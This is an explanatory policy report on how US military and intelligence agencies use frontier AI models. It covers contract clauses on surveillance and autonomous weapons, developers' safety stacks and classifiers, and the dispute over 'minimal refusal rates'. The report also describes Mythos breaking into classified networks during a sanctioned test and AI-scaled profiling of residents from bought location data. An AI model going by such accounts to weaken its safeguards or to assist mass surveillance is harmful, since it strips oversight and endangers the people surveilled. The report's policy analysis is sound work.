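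The Pentagon hasn't explained how much such a model contributes to a decision to strike. In March, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification", according to The Intercept. That phrase could cover anything from summarizing reports about a building to proposing that someone bomb it. The Pentagon could replace a summarizing tool fairly easily, but if its targeting process relied on the model's proposals, it would have to rebuild that process to do without the model.

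Anthropic may not know how the military uses its models. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept noted that when Bloomberg asked whether the company's tools had played a part, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know. A developer that sells through a contractor, for use on a classified network, can see little of what the customer does with its model, so the customer's own oversight is more important.

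### Mythos at the NSA

Most of the public information about the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos comes from anonymous sources. Two told Axios in the spring that the agency was using Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had given to about 40 organizations. One said its use had spread more widely in the Pentagon. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model, though most of the other organizations were using it to search their own systems for flaws.

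Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has given the best evidence from a named source. In June, he said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official then told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the agency had been running a controlled test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The accounts differ on how alarming the result was, but in both, Mythos attacked government networks with permission.

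The evidence of offensive use is weaker and rests mainly on the Financial Times report about Anthropic's engineers at the NSA. Mail.ru's *СМИ*, a Russian-language summary, attributes the account of the engineers to two people familiar with the matter. Summaries also differ on how far the NSA had gone. Unlike The Decoder, Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, wrote that the agency had only begun to explore offensive use and that it was unclear whether live use had begun. It is also unclear whether the engineers take part in operations or only adapt the model and teach people to use it.

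If the report is right, the NSA decides which models are dangerous and also has Anthropic employees on hand to help it use Anthropic's model. These employees might make the NSA a better judge, because they know the model's weaknesses. But they also give the agency a working relationship to protect, and Anthropic's competitors may reasonably wonder whether the NSA will treat their models as it treats Anthropic's.

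The NSA relies on Mythos partly because of a chip shortage. The newest versions of ChatGPT need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified networks have too few of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story that relies on unnamed officials. Mythos can run on older chips, so the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using it despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The officials said the government and Anthropic were finalizing a classified contract for the agency. OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't cover the NSA at the time.

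### The money from the developers' side

Suppose the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on one developer, evenly over two years. The developer would receive $25 million a quarter.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). That is about $5 billion a quarter. The last row of the table replaces OpenAI's ceiling with the $2.0 million that the Pentagon had obligated after nine and a half months, or roughly $0.6 million a quarter.

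| Developer and date | Revenue per quarter | Pentagon money per quarter | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $25 million (full ceiling) | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $25 million (full ceiling) | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $5 billion | $25 million (full ceiling) | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $5 billion | $0.6 million (obligated) | 0.01% |

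Anthropic's share fell by a factor of twelve in a year because the assumed payment stayed the same while the rest of its business grew rapidly.

Anthropic's prospectus also points to a small share, with contracts with government agencies bringing in less than 1% of total revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. In March, the company's head of public sector business told a court that it expected to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, as quoted in Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Half a year of the expected loss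 would be $75 million, or about 0.5% of that revenue. The $75 million is also more than the $50 million that the 2025 award could have paid in six months, so the award was not all of Anthropic's expected Pentagon business.

Losing the Pentagon as a direct customer would barely show in either company's accounts.

### What the agencies would lose

The Pentagon's timetable for dropping Claude is good evidence that it had come to rely on the model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Hegseth said the military would stop using Claude "immediately" but would take six months to phase it out, to avoid disrupting critical operations. The military was reportedly using Claude at the time to process intelligence and targeting data for the war with Iran. It had also used Anthropic's models in its operation in Venezuela, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).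 Part of the six months, though, may reflect how slowly any large organization replaces software.

Parts of the NSA similarly lost access to Mythos 5 in June. The loss affected testing teams and some analysts, according to unnamed people cited by Defense One. It could have disrupted some work, but the NSA may have kept earlier versions, and nobody has reported that an operation failed.

AI use is also spreading well beyond specialists. According to a Pentagon press release that Warren quoted in the July letter, more than 1.3 million staff had used the Pentagon's AI tools in five months. The figure doesn't show how many of them would struggle without the tools.

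Some military buyers are trying to avoid depending on any one developer. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, said it was building systems that let operators switch between models, including open ones made in China. If those systems work, and if the companies in the May agreements deliver, losing one developer will matter much less than it did in early 2026.

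But reliance on frontier models in general is probably growing. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and related infrastructure for the spy agencies, though Congress had not yet provided the money when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported this in May. Officials were also redirecting $800 million to get computing power sooner. The $9 billion is 45 times the ceiling of one 2025 award, and it makes sense only if the agencies expect to run frontier models for years.

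An agency with several suppliers can give up one company's model while losing little, so doing so is weak evidence that it would give up the capability. It would lose far more under a rule that barred its own staff from using any model for a certain kind of surveillance. An outsider should therefore check whether an agency kept a substitute before crediting it with restraint.

### What the revenue share leaves out

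A developer can lose much more than the Pentagon's own payments. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court the dispute put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work at risk, and could cost the company "multiple billions" once other customers reacted. Republic World reported that Rao also expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage, since it was asking the court to stop the government. Its revenue kept rising steeply afterward, but that doesn't show how much it would have earned without the dispute.

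Sales through other companies explain part of the difference. The design software maker Figma built features of its federal products on Claude, and it told investors that the dispute could hurt its own sales to the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Anthropic may count what Figma and Palantir pay for Claude as ordinary commercial revenue, even when the final user is a federal agency. The "less than 1%" in the prospectus covers contracts with government agencies, so it probably leaves out much of this business.

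Revenue is also a poor measure of use when the price is close to zero. In August 2025, the government's purchasing agency, GSA (2025), made ChatGPT available at $1 per agency. OpenAI has since counted more than a million government employees with access to ChatGPT. A developer might accept such a price to gain regular users, which could lead to larger contracts later.

The 2025 agreements gave the developers influence as well as money. According to The Intercept, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and data for testing models on military tasks. In return, they would advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of coming models. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement also provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that companies have a conflict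 of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The arrangement is also awkward for a dual-role agency, which then gets some of its information about a model's dangers from the model's seller.

The dollar value of prestige and clearances is harder to estimate. Banks and foreign governments see approval to run on a secret network as a sign that a demanding customer trusts the product. Staff with security clearances and experience on classified systems also give a developer an advantage in competing for the next contract. Investors may also care about government relations. Axios described more than $60 billion of investment in Anthropic as at risk over a single contract dispute, which is 300 times the contract's ceiling. That was a journalist's description of the exposure, and nobody had estimated a loss of that size.

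Government spending could also become a larger share of developers' revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue from public sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, according to the declarations quoted by Republic World. Federal AI obligations rose more than tenfold between 2024 and 2026, by Dawson and colleagues' count. But the developers have grown quickly too. To provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 level, the Pentagon would have to pay the company $6.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the $7.2 billion the researchers counted for all federal AI contracts.

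## Read what the contracts say about safeguards

A developer could restrain a dual-role agency by selling it a model on conditions. Whether it does so depends on the contract, and a contract can discuss surveillance and autonomous weapons at length while restricting very little. Four questions help in reading one:

1. Who interprets the limits?
2. Who can see how the agency uses the model?
3. Who can stop a use that breaks the limits?
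4. What remedy does the developer have after a breach?

If the agency controls all four answers, the contract adds almost nothing to the agency's own rules.

In a hypothetical case, a military command buys a file of phone locations from a data broker and asks a model to list the phones that spent time near a foreign consulate last month. The command is looking for foreign spies, but most of the phones belong to Americans.

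### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon used to accept some conditions from its suppliers. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the department agreed to Anthropic's usage restrictions when it awarded the company's contract in July 2025.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed this approach in his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He made speed a main criterion for buying models and required that the military have the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. A developer that wanted more time to test a military version could therefore lose a sale.

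A clause allowing "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit. In the phone-location case, the command would ask its own lawyers whether the search was legal. If they approved it, the developer would have no grounds under the contract to object.

The preference for unconstrained models may go further than contract wording. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads it as also covering technical safeguards, such as a model's trained refusals. This reading is plausible because a refusal gets in a commander's way whether or not a contract mentions it.

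The Pentagon has a serious argument for its standard. Unlike the managers of an AI company, the president and Congress are elected and answer for how the military fights. According to Castro (2026) in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, the Pentagon's position is that obeying the law is the government's job and doesn't need to be part of a vendor's code. Castro adds that the Pentagon has not claimed any intention to spy on Americans unlawfully. A supplier with a veto could use it in the middle of an operation, and several suppliers could impose different sets of rules on the same army. Even Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who worries about loosened safeguards, told The Intercept that private companies shouldn't make decisions in warfare that belong to states.

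This is a good argument against giving a supplier the final say over military operations, but it doesn't follow that the Pentagon should have the final say alone. Congress didn't vote on the January memo, and under the memo the department that wants a capability also interprets the limits on it. Castro accepts the Pentagon's ultimate authority over lawful use but wants Congress to set clearer boundaries. He also points out that suppliers in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely attach safety standards and operating limits to what they sell.

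### The civilian version

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, proposed a similar standard for civilian contracts. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". It would not have required vendors to retrain their models, so it was unclear how a model trained to refuse could comply.

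GSA dropped both provisions on June 17, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls substantial pushback from industry. The revised license covered only the purposes set out in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfill it, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

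GSA released the final clause on September 28 as a class deviation, which lets an agency apply a new contract rule before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts in November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. There is no sign that GSA restored the broad license or the ban on refusals. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that the clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms. The override matters less if the clause no longer requires an answer to every lawful request.

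The final clause gives safeguards some protection. A vendor must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can also suspend its use of a model at any time and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that phrase could mean very different things to different people. An official could use it to pressure a vendor.

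The federal government evidently doesn't need "any lawful use" terms for everything it buys. The Pentagon could answer that civilian agencies don't fight wars, but the process also differed. GSA changed its position after public comment, while Hegseth imposed the Pentagon's standard by internal memo.

### OpenAI's surveillance clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published parts of it the next day. The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow use for "all lawful purposes" and add limits, most of which refer to existing law or Pentagon policy.

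The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". According to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), this wording didn't prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers, so it probably would not have stopped the phone-location search. On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an additional clause. Its main sentence states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data.

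The clause opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws" and a list of laws that includes the Fourth Amendment. This opening could reinforce the ban, so that both the law and the contract forbid domestic surveillance, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. On the narrower reading, the command could go ahead once its lawyers had approved the search. Tillipman favors that reading because the rest of the agreement also ties its limits to authorities that the Pentagon interprets. The second sentence gives the other reading some support, though, because it specifically mentions purchased data and would add little if the Pentagon could still do whatever it considered legal with such data.

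The word **"intentionally"** could let the command argue that it meant to find foreign spies and that the Americans' phones only happened to be in the file. The published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance" or specify how to treat information about Americans that turns up during another task. Tech Policy Press raised the same problem about large datasets. Tillipman suggests either a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results or procedures that apply whenever such results appear. Without one of these, the exception for unintentional surveillance could allow much of what the rule is meant to prohibit.

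The second sentence, which records what "the Department understands", is the most useful part of the clause. It closes the gap for purchased data, and Pentagon lawyers would find it awkward to argue later against an understanding their own department had recorded. But "deliberate" has the same weakness as "intentionally". The clause would be a much stronger obstacle if the command picked out one American's phone and followed it for a week than it is to the original search.

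The phrase **"U.S. persons and nationals"** does not protect foreigners abroad. Rosen observes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has long worried American allies.

The weapons clause depends even more openly on the Pentagon's own rules. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit might shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". But in the published passages, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a date, January 25, 2023, and that passage is about testing. The promise to follow "applicable DoD directives" on intelligence has no date. The full contract may fix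 all these laws and policies in their current form, but outsiders can't check.

### The NSA exclusion

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. This may matter more than the surveillance clause for judging a dual-role agency, because if the exclusion holds, the NSA has less of a stake in OpenAI's current models than in Anthropic's Mythos.

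The exclusion doesn't appear in the contract language that OpenAI published that day, so it could be an unpublished clause, a letter or a spoken assurance. On its page, OpenAI requires "a new agreement" to lift the exclusion, but Sam Altman wrote on X, in a post quoted by Townhall, that NSA use would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification sounds easier, though OpenAI could presumably refuse either one. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's muddled messaging that week had only raised more questions.

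The exclusion applies to intelligence agencies, not to all intelligence work. OpenAI's published terms include rules for "intelligence activities", which suggests that other parts of the Pentagon may use its models for such activities. The command in the phone-location case isn't an intelligence agency, so the exclusion wouldn't affect its search.

The announcement also came three months before the June order gave the NSA its role in pre-release testing. OpenAI has since submitted its Astra model for government review. It is unclear whether the exclusion restricts what the NSA may do with a model it receives as an overseer.

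### The prohibitions Anthropic wanted

Anthropic reportedly asked for explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and for the power to enforce them itself. The Pentagon refused and then sanctioned the company. According to Tillipman, the main difference from OpenAI's deal is who has authority to interpret the limits.

Under Anthropic's terms, the question would have been whether the phone-location search was "mass domestic surveillance". Anthropic could have objected even if Pentagon lawyers had found the search legal. But "mass" and "fully" need definitions as much as "intentionally" does. The two sides could still disagree, for example, about whether a list of 200 phones counts as mass surveillance. An explicit ban doesn't prevent such disputes, but it gives the developer a say in them.

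The Pentagon found the terms hard to accept because a supplier able to enforce its own reading of them could shut off a model during an operation. Tillipman thinks the government preferred OpenAI's structure because it removed this risk.

OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. OpenAI had just won the deal that Anthropic had lost, so it had a reason to say this. It bases the claim more on technical controls than on the contract's wording.

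### Controls outside the text

OpenAI's main control is what it calls its "safety stack", a set of safeguards it runs around its models. These include classifiers, which are automated filters that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI says it alone controls the safeguards and can update them. It also runs the models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer.

These technical controls may restrict the Pentagon more than the contract does. A classifier could block the phone-location search as soon as an analyst submitted it. A contract clause helps only after someone has noticed the search, objected to it and pursued a remedy, and by then the command has its list. Technical controls also let the developer see some of what the customer does.

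However, keeping a model off a drone does not stop staff from using it in a data center to propose targets. Rosen warns that law and policy have not dealt adequately with AI that helps produce strikes without being an autonomous weapon.

It is also unclear what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Hegseth's memo seems to favor the user over the safety stack. Altman told employees he hoped the company would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". By that reasoning, the safety stack works as a control only while OpenAI's models are good enough for the government to tolerate it.

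The February 27 agreement has a section called "System Oversight" that might answer these questions, but the government redacted all of it. The agreement is among the more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained in September 2026. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this doesn't show that their oversight is weaker.

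The released pages show that the companies and the Pentagon would share a lot of information with each other. All four companies would provide strategy advice and risk forecasts in exchange for briefings on military missions. They would also send engineers and policy experts to join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google would teach seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology. Later versions of the contracts added more deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions.

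The readable parts of the documents describe briefings, advice and test data, but not a right to inspect records of military use. Through these exchanges, a developer could learn a lot about the military's plans without learning what staff ask its models to do.

OpenAI's staff may see more, because the company can place engineers inside military commands and says safety researchers with security clearances will also be "in the loop". An engineer working beside the command's analysts might notice the phone-location search. But engineers are there to help the military use the system, and secrecy rules could restrict whom they may tell. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set.

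### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Some safeguards are built into the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. These safeguards would be much less effective if the Pentagon had obtained the "minimal refusal rates" it asked for, and the record is confusing about whether it did.

The phrase appears in a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. In a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, executed contracts and no drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

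The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, saying the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, but then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

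OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said only that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it.

Both denials could be true if the two sides kept the number P00003 but changed the text before they signed, and the lawyer first confirmed the wrong file. This would also fit the February 6 signatures. But this explanation depends on a document that neither side had produced when The Intercept published its article. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed version of P00003 with that section readable.

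Reading a contract would not tell an outsider how often the military's models refuse requests. OpenAI says it does not provide "guardrails off" models, but a model can have guardrails and still refuse much less than the public version. An outsider would need test results from the model the military uses.

### Remedies after a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Whether OpenAI has any milder remedy depends partly on the type of contract.

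Under ordinary procurement rules, a company in a dispute with the government usually must keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. If it wins, it usually gets money. The government can also change the work or end the contract for its own convenience. These rules would do little to stop the phone-location search, but at least the company would know the procedure in advance.

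An other transaction agreement is a flexible federal contract for prototypes that falls outside most of these rules, including the Contract Disputes Act. The two sides may copy the standard procedures into their agreement, but they don't have to. A developer can pause its service or take a dispute to a neutral judge only if it negotiated the right to do so. A developer with a strong bargaining position might obtain better remedies than the ordinary rules provide. A developer with several competitors ready to replace it would probably get less.

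OpenAI's February deal is probably an other transaction agreement, though OpenAI didn't identify the type of contract when it announced the deal. The Intercept's documents show the deal as an expansion of OpenAI's 2025 prototype award, and Anthropic's 2025 award was an other transaction agreement, according to Tillipman.

Termination ends the whole service, including uses the developer does not object to, and it comes after the breach. It also may not work. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement. A developer that reaches the military through a contractor such as Palantir may have even less control, because its rights could depend on a separate commercial contract with that company.

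Rules for military AI increasingly come from private deals instead of statutes, which Tillipman calls "regulation by contract." The parties can change these rules quickly and without a public process. OpenAI's March amendment followed a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, and Altman announced it on social media. Public pressure improved the wording, but people can press for changes only to terms they have seen.

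A contract also binds only those who sign it. Altman told employees to expect at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If one did, the command could run its phone-location search on that company's model without breaching OpenAI's contract.

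## Check what limits the agency's own surveillance and targeting

If a contract allows any lawful use, only the law and the agency's own rules limit what the agency does with a model. Some of those limits are much easier to remove than others, so an outsider should ask who can change each one.

Courts interpret the Constitution, and neither Congress nor the president can overrule them by ordinary means. Congress can change a statute, and the president can revoke an executive order or memorandum with a signature. An agency can rewrite its own directives and manuals, so those rules restrain its staff much more than its leaders.

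The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI policy still prohibits some uses, but it lets the department's own chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including those prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive a law or a government-wide policy.

### Surveillance law

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause, to read the messages of someone in the United States. Records that a company holds about its customers have traditionally had much weaker protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception and generally required a warrant before police could make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. The justices were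 concerned partly because police could reconstruct a person's past movements at almost no cost. But they did not address collection for national security, and the case involved records that police had demanded rather than bought.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government make US phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to a target, and can search for those Americans by name without a warrant. The FBI made 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025.

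Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, a day after the House rejected an extension by 198 votes to 218 (Homeland Security News Wire, *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026). Collection continues because existing court orders stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The last day is March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

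In November, members of both parties were trying to restore the law before the new Congress arrives, possibly through the annual defense bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms and have long wanted to require warrants for searches about Americans. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that it would be a mistake to require a second approval to look at information the government had already collected for intelligence, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

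AI complicates that dispute because the rules on searches apply when someone uses search terms to pull messages out of the database. A model that summarized all of a foreign target's correspondence could describe the Americans in it without anyone typing an American's name. It is unclear whether the agencies would count that as a search about an American, so the FBI's falling numbers may be less useful for predicting the future than they seem.

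Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA doesn't cover, especially abroad. It requires agencies to handle information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general approves. No court has to approve this collection, and the president can amend the order alone.

The president might also try to replace Section 702 by executive order. On June 6, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft such an order "if necessary", the Congressional Research Service reported. Such an order would shift control of a surveillance limit from Congress to the president, and it would probably be challenged in court, because Congress meant FISA to be the exclusive law for most wiretapping inside the country.

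Agencies can also buy data. Phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records to advertisers, investors and governments. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it had bought. It said its staff had received permission to search location data from American phones five times in two and a half years. In 2023 the NSA told Wyden that it bought records of internet traffic, some of it entirely domestic, but not location data from phones known to be in the United States. The NSA's restraint on location data has some value, but the agency chose it and could reverse it without a vote in Congress.

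### Profiles of named residents

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of phone location data for a city of 500,000 people. It asks a model to compile profiles of named residents, listing their homes, workplaces, places of worship and regular contacts.

| Step | Does it need a warrant or similar court order? | Who can change the main limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the location file | No, as the agencies read the law | The president, the attorney general and the agency |
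| Match phones to names, using where each phone spends its nights and days | No | The same |
| Add public posts, property records and other bought data | No | The same |
| Search messages already collected under Section 702 for a resident's name | No, but court-approved search rules apply | Congress |
| Make a phone company hand over a resident's location history | Generally yes, for a week or more in a criminal case | The courts |
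| Read a resident's new emails or listen to calls | Yes: a criminal warrant or an order from the surveillance court | The courts and Congress |

The agency can learn most of what it wants from the first three steps, without a judge's approval. The internal procedures still require an intelligence purpose and limit how long the agency may keep information about Americans, but the executive branch writes them and decides what counts as a good enough purpose.

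A court might decide that compiling such a profile is itself a search, since *Carpenter* relied on how much a long record of someone's movements reveals. But a resident would have to find out that the profile existed before challenging it, and the agency would probably classify it.

AI doesn't change the legal answers in the table, but it eases the shortage of skilled staff that Rostoum described as a limit. Suppose an area has 500,000 residents and an analyst needs two working days to profile each one. Twenty analysts working 240 days a year could compile 2,400 profiles annually, few enough for a supervisor to ask why each person is on the list. A model could profile all 500,000 residents.

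Mistakes grow in proportion to the number of profiles. If 2% of profiles attach the wrong name to a phone, the analysts make 48 such errors a year and the model makes 10,000. A person could check each profile, but at 15 minutes each, that would take 125,000 hours, or about 65 analysts working full time for a year, and the agency has twenty. A rule requiring a person to check every profile would therefore restore much of the old limit on surveillance. The agency could avoid that limit if the rule required only "human oversight", because it could comply by checking a sample.

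AI could make surveillance easier to police in one respect, because an agency can log every request to a model and every record the model retrieves. Logging everything a human analyst reads is harder. The logs would help only if someone without a stake in the program read them.

### Directive 3000.09

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever tool picks the target. But no judge approves a strike in advance, so the Pentagon's own rules matter more for targeting than for surveillance.

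The best known of these rules is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012. It defines such a weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, and that version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

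Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and doesn't cover early research, Breaking Defense reported. An unnamed Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive's definition covers weapons that need no operator once they are running. Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work, because the Pentagon refused to discuss them for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

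The directive also barely covers models that only propose targets for a person to approve, as Claude may have done inside Maven. NOTUS noted reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on those attacks at once, and some of the planning must have come earlier, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But it does show why outsiders can't judge how carefully targets are reviewed just from knowing that a person approves them.

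The Pentagon's longer-term plans go further. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. A chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that fast-moving wars may require fully autonomous ones. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That reply is about current systems, so it doesn't contradict the chapter's account of future ones.

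On June 5, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Horowitz was less worried because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. That is a fair point about malfunctions, but a reliable weapon can still leave too little room for human judgment.

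The Pentagon's stake in the outcome is growing as it rewrites the rule. It plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate the powers already available if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want.

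The Pentagon follows its softer AI rules unevenly. In a 2021 memo, it set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, which GAO reported on this October, of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten positions by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

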